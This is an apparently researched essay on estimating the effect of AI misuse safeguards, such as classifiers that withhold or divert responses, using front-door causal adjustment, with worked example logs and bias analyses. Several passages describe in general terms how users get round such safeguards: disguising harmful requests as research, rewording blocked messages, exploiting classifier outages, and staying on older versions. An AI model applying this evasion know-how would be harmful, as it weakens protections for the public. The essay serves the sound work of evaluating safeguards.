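| Unexposed | Answered | 18% | 18% |
| Unexposed | Withheld | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Averaging over the two exposure levels gives a misuse rate of 29% if the system answered every request and 5% if it withheld every response. The difference is 24 points, as before. The safeguard still raises the share of withheld responses by 40 points, so the front-door estimate is still 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 points.

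| | True misuse rate | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on every request | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Safeguard on no request | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| Effect of the safeguard | −11.6 points | −9.6 points |

Both estimated rates are wrong by 1 point, in opposite directions. Half of the requests in the log were exposed, so each estimate includes half of the deterrence. The algebra is the same for any direct effect δ that doesn't depend on M. Let r(m, a′) be the misuse rate that a cell of the log would have without the direct effect. Then

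Σₐ′ E[Y | m, a′] P(a′) = Σₐ′ r(m, a′) P(a′) + δ · P(A = 1)

The last term contains neither m nor a, so it adds the same amount to the estimates with and without the safeguard and cancels in their difference.

The formula removes hidden intent in much the same way. In a linear model that Fulcher and colleagues work through, the average outcome is θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂m + θ₃am, and exposure raises the average of M by β₁. Leaving out covariates, the front-door estimate is

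β₁ · (θ₂ + θ₃ · E[A])

The coefficient θ₁ drops out of the formula. It measures how much more misuse exposed users commit than unexposed users at M = 0, both because their intentions differ and because exposure affects them directly. These two reasons can't be separated using the log, so the formula omits both.

The estimate for exposed users (the ATT) has the same gap. It is a fall of 13.44 points with or without deterrence, but deterrence increases the true fall to 15.44 points. The formula uses only exposed users' misuse rates, which deterrence has already lowered.

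A direct effect that depends on M doesn't fully cancel out of the front-door estimate. If deterrence lowers misuse by 2 points, but only among users who get an answer, the safeguard's true effect is a 10.4-point reduction, but the front-door estimate is 9.2 points.

The front-door estimate is a lower bound on the benefit if every path that bypasses the logged event lowers misuse by a constant amount, but it can be badly wrong if some of those paths raise misuse. For example, if exposure to the safeguard provoked users into 12 points more misuse through such a path, the safeguard would increase misuse by 2.4 points overall, but the formula would still give a 9.6-point reduction.

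An analyst might look for bypassing paths by checking whether exposure still predicts misuse among requests with the same value of M. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) shows that this test checks complete mediation and certain no-confounding conditions jointly. The original constructed log would fail the test despite complete mediation, because a larger share of exposed than unexposed users meant harm.

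### Estimating only what withholding responses does

A developer may not need the effect of the whole safeguard programme. Fulcher and colleagues show that, without complete mediation, the front-door formula can still estimate a narrower quantity, the population intervention indirect effect:

PIIE = E[Y] − E[Y(A, M(0))]

The second term is the misuse rate if every request kept its actual exposure, but the system withheld responses only where it would have done so without the safeguard. Deterrence, bans and identity checks stay as they were. In the example with deterrence, the observed misuse rate is 17.48% and the front-door estimate of the second term is 24.2%, so the PIIE is a fall of 6.72 points. This is smaller than 9.6 points because only half of the requests were exposed. Dividing 6.72 by 0.5 gives the 13.44-point fall among exposed users.

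Fulcher and colleagues applied this to 4,102 pregnant women in Zanzibar. An app classified each woman's risk and recommended how much to save for the birth. It recommended more for high-risk women because it directed them to referral hospitals. A woman's risk category could also affect her savings in other ways, so complete mediation was implausible. But software produced the mediator, the recommended amount, from largely known inputs, much as it does in a safeguard.

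Families had saved $14.09 on average. If high-risk women had received the recommendations for lower-risk women, the average would have been an estimated $0.14 lower, with a 95% interval from $0.32 lower to $0.03 higher. Fulcher and colleagues concluded that the recommendations affected savings, but the two estimates whose intervals excluded zero both depended on a correct model of savings.

The PIIE requires a cross-world assumption instead of complete mediation. Y(a, m) must be independent of M(a*) given exposure and covariates, even when a and a* differ. For a safeguard, the assumption is about the relationship between how a user would behave with the check on and whether the system would have withheld the same response with the check off. No experiment can observe both for one request, so nobody can test the assumption directly.

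This assumption can fail when users change their requests because of the safeguard. Suppose exposed users disguise what they write, and the wording affects both withholding and misuse. Y(A, M(0)) then combines the outcome under the disguised wording with the withholding decision under the wording the user would have chosen without the safeguard. The log contains only the disguised wording.

### Chronic pain, opioids and the blocking rule

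Wen and colleagues object to basing decisions on a quantity that no experiment could measure, and propose one that an experiment could. Their example is an earlier study that used the front-door formula to estimate how much chronic pain raises mortality through opioid prescriptions. Pain can also shorten lives in other ways, such as through long-term stress, so prescriptions don't account for its whole effect. It's also unclear what it would mean to intervene on someone's chronic pain.

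Wen and colleagues instead consider the doctor's perception that a patient has chronic pain. They call this an intervening variable, because it comes between pain and prescribing and a policy can change it. Doctors could learn to make prescribing decisions as if the patient had no chronic pain. The front-door formula estimates the effect of this policy if:

- the doctor's perception matches the patient's actual pain in the data
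- pain affects prescribing only through that perception
- the perception affects mortality only through prescribing
- the recorded covariates include every common cause of pain and prescribing, and of prescribing and death.

The calculation also needs overlap and a well-defined policy. Pain itself may affect mortality by any route other than the doctor's perception.

The data covered 12,037 people in a US health survey, of whom about 16% had chronic pain and 5% reported using opioids. Wen and colleagues estimated that the policy would have lowered five-year mortality by 0.25 percentage points, to 8.55% (95% interval for the reduction 0.09 to 0.40). The three-year estimate was similar, at 0.22 points, but its interval ran from −0.33 to 0.82. With a simpler estimator based only on weighting, the estimated effect was practically zero at both times. The policy is clearly defined, but the evidence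 that it would save lives depends on the choice of estimator.

The idea fits a safeguard fairly well: the blocking rule takes the place of the doctor's perception, and notices, bans and identity checks are the other ways exposure can affect misuse. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) generalizes the idea by dividing an exposure into two components, one acting through the mediator and the other around it. Identifying their separate effects requires only assumptions about a single world. Wen and colleagues' survey didn't record doctors' perceptions, so they had to assume these matched patients' pain. A developer can switch off the blocking rule and leave everything else running, so an experiment could check the estimate.

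In the example with deterrence, switching off the extra blocking would raise misuse among exposed users from 19.84% to 33.28%. The 33.28% figure helps a developer decide whether to keep the blocking rule. Deciding whether to scrap the whole programme requires a different figure, 35.28%, which the formula can't provide.

Recording the wording of requests can help here. Wen and colleagues discuss a similar problem with antidepressants. Pain can lead patients to take them, and they may affect both opioid prescribing and mortality. In that case the PIIE is no longer identified, but the effect of the doctor's perception still is. A safeguard can similarly lead users to disguise their requests, which may affect both blocking and misuse. The analyst can include the text of the request among the covariates, even though users wrote it after exposure, and estimate the effect of changing the blocking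 rule while users keep writing what they actually wrote.

If blocking stopped, users would probably soon find out and change what they write, because they would be less deterred. The blocking rule would then affect misuse through its reputation as well as through individual responses, which violates the third condition in the list. The narrower estimate is therefore most credible for small or recent changes to the blocking rule.

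### Adding more events to the mediator

Another solution is to include the mediators on the bypassing paths in M. The front-door criterion allows M to be a set of variables, and *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* states the criterion for a set of mediators that together intercept every directed path from exposure to outcome. M could record withheld responses, warnings, bans, identity checks and a score for how much risky detail each answer contained.

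But the other front-door conditions must then hold for all of these events. Intent influences the detail in an answer, because users with different aims ask for different things. Bans depend on a user's earlier conduct, which also reflects intent. Adding such events may remove a small error from a bypassing path but introduce a larger one from confounding.

Overlap also fails if only exposed users see a warning. Another problem is that some deterrence leaves no event to record. If the unit is an account's first cybersecurity request in a month, people who decide not to send one don't appear in the data. The developer could instead study all accounts and include the number of requests in M, but users choose that number, so their intent would confound it.

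Capturing more paths doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the total effect. If deterrence lowers misuse by 2 points and altered requests raise it by 2, the two effects cancel and the original estimate of 9.6 is correct. Adding only deterrence to M would then move the estimate away from the total effect, to 11.6. An estimate with several mediators is best read as the effect through those events alone.

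A developer can sometimes measure a bypassing path separately. For example, if the deterrence came from a warning, the developer could show it to a random selection of unexposed accounts without taking protection away from anyone. If the warning lowered their misuse by 2 points and worked equally well on exposed users, the developer could add those 2 points to the front-door estimate of 9.6 to get the correct total of 11.6.

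## Does hidden intent confound the flag

Even if a safeguard reduced misuse only by withholding responses, front-door adjustment would also require that hidden intent affect which responses the system withholds only through exposure and recorded covariates. In most fields, a hidden cause affects the mediator by accident. But developers build misuse classifiers to pick out requests that look harmful, so hidden intent affects which responses the system withholds.

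Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such classifier. Anthropic trains it on data based on written rules for which biology content to block and which to allow. People who want to make a weapon tend to ask for different things from people who want their lab results explained, so intent affects the flag through the text of the request, and the flag affects whether the user gets an answer. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If they succeed, the classifier stops careless attackers more often than skilled ones, which is another way for intent to affect the flag.

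### An estimate that is too small

The first of two invented examples changes the constructed log only by making withholding depend on intent. With the extra check, the system withholds 90% of responses to harmful users and 10% of responses to other users. Without it, the rates are 40% and 5%. The rest of the log is unchanged. Half of the 10,000 requests come from harmful users, and 80% of harmful users and 20% of other users are exposed to the check. Harmful users commit misuse in 50% of cases after an answer and 10% after a withheld response. For other users, the rates are 10% and 2%.

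| Exposure | Response | Requests | Cases of misuse | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Answered | 1,300 | 290 | 22.3% |
| Exposed | Withheld | 3,700 | 362 | 9.8% |
| Unexposed | Answered | 4,400 | 680 | 15.5% |
| Unexposed | Withheld | 600 | 44 | 7.3% |

With the check on every request, harmful users would commit misuse in 14% of cases (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%) and other users in 9.2% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%), for an average of 11.6%. With the check on no request, the rates would be 34% and 9.6%, for an average of 21.8%. The check's true effect is to reduce misuse by 10.2 percentage points.

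An analyst who sees only the log would calculate the front-door estimate as follows:

- Exposure raises the share of withheld responses from 12% to 74%, or by 62 points.
- If every request got an answer, misuse would be 0.5 × 22.3% + 0.5 × 15.5% = 18.9%.
- If the system withheld every response, misuse would be 0.5 × 9.8% + 0.5 × 7.3% = 8.6%.
- Withholding therefore lowers misuse by 10.3 points, and the safeguard lowers it by 0.62 × 10.3 = 6.4 points.

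The front-door estimate is closer to the truth than the raw comparison, which shows misuse falling by only 1.4 points, but it understates the benefit by more than a third. For exposed users, the front-door estimate is a fall of 7.8 points, while the true fall is 16.1.

The estimates of both links are wrong. Exposure raises withholding by 50 points for harmful users and 5 points for the others, an average of 27.5. The estimate from the log is 62 points because the exposed group contains more harmful users, whose responses the system withholds more often anyway. Withholding lowers misuse by an average of 24 points, but the estimate from the log is 10.3 because the people who got answers were mostly harmless.

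Correcting both links would still give too low an estimate, 0.275 × 24 = 6.6 points. The safeguard does most of its extra withholding among harmful users, where withholding also prevents the most misuse, and this overlap is lost when the two averages are multiplied. The correct calculation multiplies the links separately for each kind of user and then averages the results, which gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.05 × 8) = 10.2 points, but the log doesn't record which kind each user is.

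Thoemmes and Kim derive a formula for the bias in linear models. Let α be the effect of exposure on the mediator and β the effect of the mediator on the outcome, with all variables scaled to have a variance of one. Let δ_AM, δ_MY and δ_AY be the associations that hidden causes create between each pair of variables. With complete mediation, the bias is

δ_AM · β + (α + δ_AM) · (δ_MY − δ_AY · δ_AM) / [1 − (α + δ_AM)²]

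For a useful safeguard, α is positive and β is negative. If harmful intent makes exposure, withholding and misuse all more likely, the first term is negative and exaggerates the benefit, while the second is positive and makes the benefit look smaller, especially when exposure strongly predicts withholding. The analyst cannot tell from the log which term is larger.

Simulations by Guo, Wen and Shpitser show that the bias can be downward or upward. In one, the true effect was 0.258 and the front-door estimate averaged 0.161. In the other, the true effect was 0.169 and the estimate averaged 0.301. These averages come from samples of 6,000, and samples of 1,000 gave almost the same results.

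### An estimate with the wrong sign

In the second example, the system would answer every request if it had no safeguard. Of 100,000 exposed users, 10% have harmful intent. The safeguard blocks 90% of these users and 2% of the others. The rate of later misuse among users with harmful intent is 30% if they are blocked and 50% if they get an answer. For the others, the rates are 0% and 1%.

| Response | Harmful users | Other users | Cases of later misuse | Misuse rate |
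|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1,000 | 88,200 | 1,382 | 1.5% |
| Blocked | 9,000 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 25.0% |

Of the 100,000 users, 4,082 (4.1%) commit misuse. Without the safeguard, 5,000 harmful users and 900 others would have done so, a rate of 5.9%. The safeguard therefore lowers misuse among exposed users by 1.8 percentage points.

When nothing is withheld without the safeguard, the front-door formula for exposed users reduces to their overall misuse rate minus the rate among those who got an answer, as derived earlier:

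ATT = 4.08% − 1.55% = +2.5 points

The formula makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It uses the answered users to estimate what all exposed users would have done without the safeguard, but only 1.1% of the answered users have harmful intent, compared with 10% of the whole group.

Making the classifier more accurate increases the error in the front-door estimate. If it blocked 99% of harmful users and 1% of the others, the true fall in misuse would grow to 2.0 points and the estimated rise to 2.9. If the system blocked the same number of users at random, the estimate would be correct, but misuse would fall by only 0.3 points.

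Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Among people asking about biology, whether a query was blocked therefore depended little on intent, but few answered queries were left for comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The new classifier allows many more harmless requests, so a block has probably become a stronger sign of harmful intent.

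Randomly assigning the safeguard wouldn't fix the front-door estimate either. The raw comparison would then correctly show a fall of 1.8 points, but the front-door formula would still show a rise of 2.5, because its reduced form leaves out the unexposed group. Thoemmes and Kim likewise show that a hidden cause shared only by the mediator and the outcome biases the front-door estimate but not the simple comparison. Front-door adjustment protects against a hidden cause of the treatment and the outcome only if that cause doesn't also affect the mediator.

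### Holding the classifier's inputs fixed

The strongest reply to this objection is that a classifier has no access to intent. It computes a score from text and other recorded data, so a spy and a student who send identical inputs get the same score. If the analyst compares only requests with identical inputs, intent can't explain why the system withheld one response and released another.

*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) makes this argument for algorithms in general. An algorithm decides using only its observable inputs, so among cases with the same inputs, its decisions are unrelated to anything the analyst cannot observe. Narita and Yata applied the idea to the COVID-19 relief money that the US government gave hospitals under a fixed eligibility rule. Ordinary regression suggested that hospitals took 5.58 more COVID-19 patients for every extra $1 million. When Narita and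 Yata used the rule to find comparable hospitals, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect.

For a safeguard, let W be everything the system uses to decide whether to withhold a response, apart from exposure, and let ε be any remaining chance. Then M is a function of A, W and ε. If ε is unrelated to intent among requests with the same exposure and inputs,

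P(M = 1 | A, W, U) = P(M = 1 | A, W)

The analyst can include W in the covariates, X. If ε is also unrelated to exposure and to what users would do after each kind of response, the mediator is unconfounded in the sense Guo and colleagues require.

Intent may still affect both exposure to the safeguard and misuse. For example, two users might send the same text, but one has chosen a faster model without the extra check. Back-door adjustment for the text would not account for that choice, but front-door adjustment would, which is its main advantage.

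The analyst may not need to model the text. If one classifier's score and the exposure determine the probability of withholding, requests with the same score are comparable even if their wording differs. A developer can save that score for every request. If several classifiers and the model's own refusals affect withholding, the analyst needs every score and the probability that the model would refuse.

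### Why identical inputs leave little to compare

If the classifier always makes the same decision for the same inputs, holding them fixed leaves no overlap, even with unlimited data.

In the second example, suppose the analyst compares only users whose scores fall on the same side of the threshold. None of the 10,800 users above it got an answer, so the log doesn't show how many would have committed misuse if they had. The safeguard raised misuse by 2.7 points if none of them would have, and lowered it by 8.1 points if all of them would have. Adjusting for the inputs therefore replaces a wrong estimate with a range too wide to be useful. Using a flexible model might hide this problem, because it would predict the missing misuse rate from the harmless requests that did get answers.

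Unexposed users with equally high scores did get answers, but the developer could use their misuse rate only by assuming that exposed and unexposed users with the same score have the same intentions, which is the back-door assumption it was trying to avoid.

Narita and Yata give a precise condition for estimating an effect from an algorithm's data. They average the probability of a positive decision over a small neighbourhood around a set of inputs, then shrink the neighbourhood. The effect there can be estimated only if this average stays strictly between 0 and 1. For a fixed rule, that happens only at the boundary between the two decisions, so the data support only a threshold comparison like the one on Facebook. That comparison doesn't cover requests that look clearly dangerous, because they are far from the boundary.

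We can estimate the effect for those requests only if something other than the inputs changes the decision. But such variation isn't necessarily random. For example, user reports also led to deletions on Facebook, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treat those reports as an unobserved influence.

### Outages, new versions and response sampling

An outage is the simplest source of variation. Suppose the classifier in the second example fails at random for 1% of users, and the system answers them. Of the 10,800 users it would have blocked, 108 get an answer, including 90 with harmful intent. About 42% of the 108 go on to commit misuse, compared with 25% of the blocked users, a difference of 16.8 points. The safeguard would normally block 10.8% of users, so the estimated reduction in misuse is 0.108 × 16.8 = 1.8 points, which matches the true effect. The 95% interval is wide, from a reduction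 of about 0.8 points to one of 2.8, because the estimate depends on only 108 people who got an answer.

This is the same comparison as in a randomized holdout, with the outage in place of random assignment. It would be biased if attackers noticed the outage and rushed to use it. If twice as many harmful users got through, the estimated fall would be 2.2 points. The comparison also requires the system to release responses when the classifier fails. If the system withholds them instead, the outage affects harmless requests and provides no information about requests that the classifier normally blocks.

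A new classifier version can also lead the system to answer a request that it used to block. To compare outcomes before and after the change, the analyst has to assume that the people who send a given text have the same mix of intentions in both periods. Adjusting for the exact date wouldn't help, because the date determines the version, so overlap would fail again. Kireyev found that changes over time made little difference to estimated effects on continued use. In his largest samples, adjusting for calendar time moved the estimates by at most 0.13 points, even though the refusal rate tripled during the period.

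A before-and-after comparison of the biology update has another limitation. The retrained classifier newly allows requests that Anthropic considers benign, and Anthropic checked that it would still generally block harmful requests and research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The comparison would therefore mostly measure the effect of blocking people who were unlikely to do harm.

The cyber classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon researchers' report is more promising because it targets a known way around the safeguards. However, it also affects legitimate developers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic had also withdrawn its latest models, and the people who returned may have differed from those who used Fable 5 before.

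The third source is the randomness in a model's responses. This randomness is smallest for requests the model nearly always refuses, and it doesn't affect classifiers that score only the prompt.

Randomness in responses can also bias the estimate when a classifier checks the model's output. Suppose the same request produces ten drafts. The classifier blocks the six that contain working attack code, and the four vague ones reach users. Intent doesn't affect which draft each user gets, but the misuse that follows the vague drafts is a poor guide to what would have happened if all ten had gone out. Comparing answered with blocked requests would then understate the safeguard's benefit.

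Intent could also influence refusals through the randomness setting, because a user determined to get a harmful answer might adjust it until the model complied. Users of the LMSYS site could change this setting, but the data do not record what they chose. On WildChat, at least 99.6% of conversations in each group that Kireyev studied used the same standard setting.

### Inputs that change or go unrecorded

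Users can edit their messages in response to the safeguard. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the requests that may trigger a switch to a weaker model, and says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. A user's second attempt therefore depends on what happened to the first. Even if the new message is harmless, the original request may still be in the conversation and trigger the safeguard again.

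Using only each account's first request avoids most of this problem, as long as exposed users don't already know more about the safeguard than unexposed ones. If they do, holding the text fixed excludes from the estimate any effect the safeguard has by changing what people write. The estimate then applies only to the narrower question from the previous section, which is what happens if the blocking rule changes but users write the same requests.

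Anthropic's classifiers read files and search results as well as the typed message, so two users can type the same words and get different decisions. The analyst therefore has to hold the files and search results fixed too, so a log of only the typed message is not enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. It also describes classifiers that use a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. A developer could probably reproduce these values by running the same model version on the same inputs, if it has kept both. Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so an analyst might have to rerun the classifier within that time.

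Embeddings are a poor substitute for the full text. Kireyev describes two prompts with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. One user asked for something bad to say while cursing at neighbours, and the model refused. The other asked for something harmful to say while destroying someone else's house, and the model answered. The words that differ could easily affect both a refusal and the chance of later harm. Saved classifier scores avoid this problem when the classifier blocks a prompt, but the model's own refusals may still depend on details that neither the score nor the embedding captures.

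If the flag also depends on account history, intent confounds it even when the text is identical. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards by taking account of various trust signals about accounts. Suppose 1,000 exposed users send the same text. The system answers 500 users with trusted accounts, 2% of whom are harmful. It blocks the other 500, 20% of whom are harmful. With the misuse rates from the second example, 2% of the answered users and 6% of the blocked users commit misuse. Blocking appears to raise misuse by 4 points, but it lowers misuse among the blocked users by 4.8 points.

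The analyst can add the trust signals to the covariates if the log records their values at the time of the system's decision. But if the text and the signals together determine every block, overlap fails again. If a reviewer's impression of an account influences its trust level, the analyst also needs to know everything relevant that the reviewer saw. Earlier blocks may also have lowered the account's trust level, so the account's history may already contain effects of the safeguard.

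### When the reply holds

The reply works only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The log contains every input that affected the decision, including account signals, or scores that fully summarize them.
2. Exposure did not change those inputs, or the developer wants to know only the effect of the blocking rule on requests as users actually wrote them.
3. The system sometimes answered and sometimes withheld responses to requests with the same inputs, in every exposure group where the formula needs both.
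4. Whatever made the difference was unrelated to the user's intent and did not also select weaker or stronger answers.

A developer could plausibly meet the front-door conditions for each account's first request if the classifier used only saved inputs and occasionally failed because of a random technical fault. The conditions would be much harder to meet for a classifier that uses account history, or for requests that the system always blocks. If some inputs are missing, the proxy methods of Guo, Wen and Shpitser may be an alternative, but they require other assumptions about hidden intent.

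When the third and fourth conditions hold, the developer can use a small natural experiment in the log to estimate the effect of withholding responses, without comparing exposed with unexposed users. If the system would answer every request without the safeguard, the developer can calculate the safeguard's effect on exposed users from that estimate and the share of exposed requests it blocks. If the model also refuses some requests by itself, the front-door formula adds an estimate of how much exposure changes withholding, and it remains valid even if exposed and unexposed users differ in intent.

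## Testing and relaxing the front-door conditions

A developer may wrongly believe, based on its system's design, that a withheld response meets the front-door conditions. Recording one extra variable, called an anchor, can make the conditions partly testable. If they fail because intent affects withholding, two recorded proxies for intent may still be enough to estimate the safeguard's effect on misuse. A developer with neither an anchor nor proxies can calculate how strongly intent would have to influence withholding to change the conclusion.

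### Why the basic log cannot reveal a failure

Any log of exposure, mediator and outcome fits the front-door model, even if the system that produced the log violates the model. For example, in the constructed log where the extra check withheld 90% of responses to harmful users and 10% of responses to others, the front-door estimate was a 6.4 percentage point fall in misuse, but the true fall was 10.2 points.

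A different population would produce the same log. Suppose exposed users are all one type of person and unexposed users are all another. The first type commits misuse in 22.3% of cases after an answer and 9.8% after a withheld response. For the second type, the rates are 15.5% and 7.3%. The system withholds 74% of responses to exposed requests and 12% of the rest, and nothing else about the user matters. All the front-door conditions hold in this population, and the safeguard does reduce misuse by 6.4 points. No test that uses only A, M and Y can distinguish the two populations, however large the log. The same construction works for any log.

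### How an anchor makes the conditions testable

Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, showed how an anchor variable, Z, can help test the front-door conditions. An anchor is associated with exposure but not caused by it, and it affects the outcome only through exposure and the mediator. It may affect the mediator directly.

Imagine that the developer answers every request. Under complete mediation, exposure then makes no difference to misuse. The anchor should make no difference either, because it could act only through exposure and withholding. If the front-door conditions hold, the analyst can calculate the misuse rate in this imagined situation separately for each value of the anchor:

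Σₐ P(a | z) · E[Y | m, a, z]

The result should be the same for every z. This restriction is a Verma constraint, a type of restriction that Thomas Verma and Pearl described in 1990. It differs from ordinary independence because the anchor and misuse are usually associated among requests with the same exposure and response.

Suppose the anchor is the region where a user lives, and two regions have the same mix of intentions. In region 1, the check covers 80% of harmful users and 20% of others, as in the original constructed log. In region 2, it covers 40% of harmful users and 10% of others. Withholding does not depend on intent.

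| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests exposed | 50% | 25% |
| Misuse after an answer, exposed | 42% | 42% |
| Misuse after an answer, unexposed | 18% | 26% |
| Average, weighted by exposure | 30% | 30% |

The weighted averages match, as the constraint requires. If withholding depended on intent, as it does in the log with the 6.4-point estimate, the averages would be 18.9% and 22.0%, and we could detect the dependence from the difference.

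A direct effect is harder to detect. If exposure also deterred some users and lowered their misuse by 2 points, the averages would be 29% and 29.5%. The 0.5-point gap is the direct effect multiplied by the difference in exposure between the regions (2 × 0.25). With 10,000 requests from each region, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, so the analyst would usually detect the dependence on intent but miss the deterrence.

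Bhattacharya and Nabi proved that if the constraint holds, the analyst can estimate the effect with the front-door formula or a closely related one. The proof assumes that M is a mediator, that Z is associated with the outcome once exposure and mediator are fixed, and that no effects cancel by coincidence. But a violated constraint doesn't prove that the front-door conditions fail, because the anchor may affect the outcome directly.

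### Three tests and their power

Using simple regression models in the formula can lead an analyst to reject the conditions even when they hold. Bhattacharya and Nabi therefore proposed two tests based on weights, the primal and the dual. The weights make the log resemble one in which the developer had set everyone's exposure. Each test fits two regressions to the weighted log, one that predicts the outcome from the mediator, covariates and anchor, and another that leaves out the anchor. If the anchor still improves the predictions, the test rejects the conditions.

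The primal test uses weights calculated from the exposure and outcome models, while the dual test uses weights from the mediator model. Guo and colleagues adapted both tests for machine learning. To judge whether an improvement could be due to chance, they shuffle the anchor's values across observations many times and repeat the comparison each time.

They also introduced a doubly robust test. It estimates the average outcome for each combination of anchor and mediator values, then checks whether the averages differ between anchor values. The test is valid if either the exposure and outcome models are correct or the mediator and anchor models are. The anchor and mediator must have a limited number of values. The test can miss a failure that raises misuse for some kinds of request and lowers it for others, because it averages over the covariates.

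Guo and colleagues compared the tests on 200 simulated datasets of each size, with misspecified models. The table shows how often each test rejected the front-door conditions, which should be about 5% of the time when the conditions hold.

| Test | Simulated situation | 500 observations | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Conditions hold | 6% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Doubly robust | Hidden causes of the mediator | 9% | 32% | 80.5% |
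| Doubly robust | Direct effect of exposure | 52.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Dual | Conditions hold | 76% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Primal | Conditions hold | 31% | 19% | 14% |
| Primal | Hidden causes of the mediator | 12% | 7.5% | 11.5% |

The dual test usually rejected valid conditions, and more data made this worse. The primal test gave fewer false alarms but rarely detected hidden causes of the mediator. Only the doubly robust test was reliable when the conditions held.

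Even that test had little power to detect hidden causes of the mediator, the failure a developer has most reason to expect. At 500 observations, it rejected only slightly more often than it would by chance. Its power would differ with stronger or weaker confounding. Most safeguard logs contain far more than 10,000 requests, but if misuse is rare, even a large log may give the test little power.

In Bhattacharya and Nabi's simulations with 5,000 observations, the average bias was 0.04 when a test correctly accepted the front-door conditions and 0.28 when it wrongly accepted them. A test that doesn't reject the conditions therefore provides modest support for the front-door estimate, especially if the anchor changes exposure only a little.

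### What could serve as an anchor

In medicine, an anchor is often an earlier measurement of the mediator. Bhattacharya and Nabi studied whether smoking causes heart disease by raising blood pressure, and used a history of high blood pressure as the anchor. The test did not reject the conditions (p = 0.5), and they estimated that smoking raised the risk of heart disease by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.1).

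The equivalent for a safeguard would be an account's past flags or withheld responses. These are bad anchors because they reflect intent, which affects misuse whatever the safeguard does. Suppose 80% of previously flagged users are harmful, compared with 20% of the rest. With the misuse rates from the constructed log, if everyone were answered, 42% of the flagged users and 18% of the rest would commit misuse. The test would therefore reject the front-door conditions even if they held.

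The region where a safeguard launches first is more promising, provided that users in different regions have similar intentions. They may not, since fraud and hacking are more common in some countries than in others. Randomizing the launch order would solve this. Software version could also work if the developer assigns it regardless of who the user is. If users choose when to update, attackers may stay on an old version to avoid the check. Software version would also fail if the new version gives more capable answers, because it would then affect misuse even among users who got an answer.

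Front-door adjustment can be unnecessary if the anchor, here region, affects misuse only through exposure. Region is then an instrumental variable, and the developer can compare the regions directly. In the two-region example, the overall misuse rates are 18.48% and 21.84%. Dividing the 3.36-point difference by the 25-point difference in exposure gives an estimated reduction in misuse of 13.4 points among users whom the check covers in region 1 but would not have covered in region 2. This calculation needs no mediator and would include deterrence. It doesn't give the 9.6-point average for all users, because the effect differs between users.

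The anchor is more useful when it can't serve as an instrument. For example, a software version might extend the check to more users and also lower the blocking threshold. The version would then affect withholding directly, which rules it out as an instrument but not as an anchor.

*Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu, 2023) offers a test that uses ordinary independence and needs no anchor, but the analyst must know and record everything that exposure directly affects. For a safeguard, that would include what users know or suspect about the check, which no log contains.

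### Using two proxies for intent

If intent affects withholding, better testing won't rescue the front-door formula. Guo, Wen and Shpitser published an alternative in July 2026. In their causal graph, one hidden cause may affect exposure, mediator and outcome, while others affect only exposure and outcome. Exposure must still affect the outcome only through the mediator. If the log recorded the hidden cause, U, that affects all three, the analyst could use

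E[Y | do(a)] = Σᵤ Σₘ Σₐ′ E[Y | a′, m, u] · P(m | a, u) · P(a′, u)

Their method replaces U with two recorded proxies, which we can call V₁ and V₂. Both must carry information about intent. Once intent is fixed, the proxies must also be unrelated to each other and to most of the other variables. Guo, Wen and Shpitser give several sets of conditions, two of which allow these exceptions:

| | V₁ may also be related to | V₂ may also be related to |
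|---|---|---|
| First set | Exposure | Outcome |
| Second set | Mediator | Exposure and outcome |

A third set is stricter but lets the analyst recover the full distribution of the data, including the hidden cause.

The proxies must also satisfy a completeness condition, which requires them to vary enough with intent to distinguish its values. Suppose there are only two kinds of intent, and V₂ records whether a user paid with a prepaid card.

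| | Prepaid card | Other payment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | 60% | 40% |
| Other intent | 20% | 80% |

The determinant of this two-by-two matrix is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4, which isn't zero, so the two kinds of user have different payment patterns. If both rows were the same, the determinant would be zero and payment would carry no information about intent. A two-value proxy would also be inadequate if there were three kinds of intent, such as attack, defence and curiosity. The formal condition requires the mix of intentions to vary enough with the proxy within the relevant groups of exposure and mediator. Analysts can't test this because they don't observe intent.

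Nor do they need to know the percentages in the matrix. Return to the log in which withholding depends on intent, and consider the 1,300 exposed users who got an answer. Suppose V₁ divides them into two groups:

| Group | Users | Paid with a prepaid card | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ = 1 | 300 | 40% | 30% |
| V₁ = 0 | 1,000 | 30% | 20% |

The analyst looks for one number for prepaid users, h₁, and another for everyone else, h₀, that reproduce both misuse rates:

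0.4 · h₁ + 0.6 · h₀ = 30%

0.3 · h₁ + 0.7 · h₀ = 20%

The solution is h₁ = 90% and h₀ = −10%. These are values of a bridge function, not misuse rates, so one can be negative. Of all 10,000 users in the log, 40% paid with a prepaid card. If every request got an answer, the misuse rate would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × (−10%) = 30%. This matches the true figure, whereas the ordinary front-door calculation gave 18.9%. A second bridge function does the same for the link between exposure and withholding, and the analyst combines the two to estimate the safeguard's effect.

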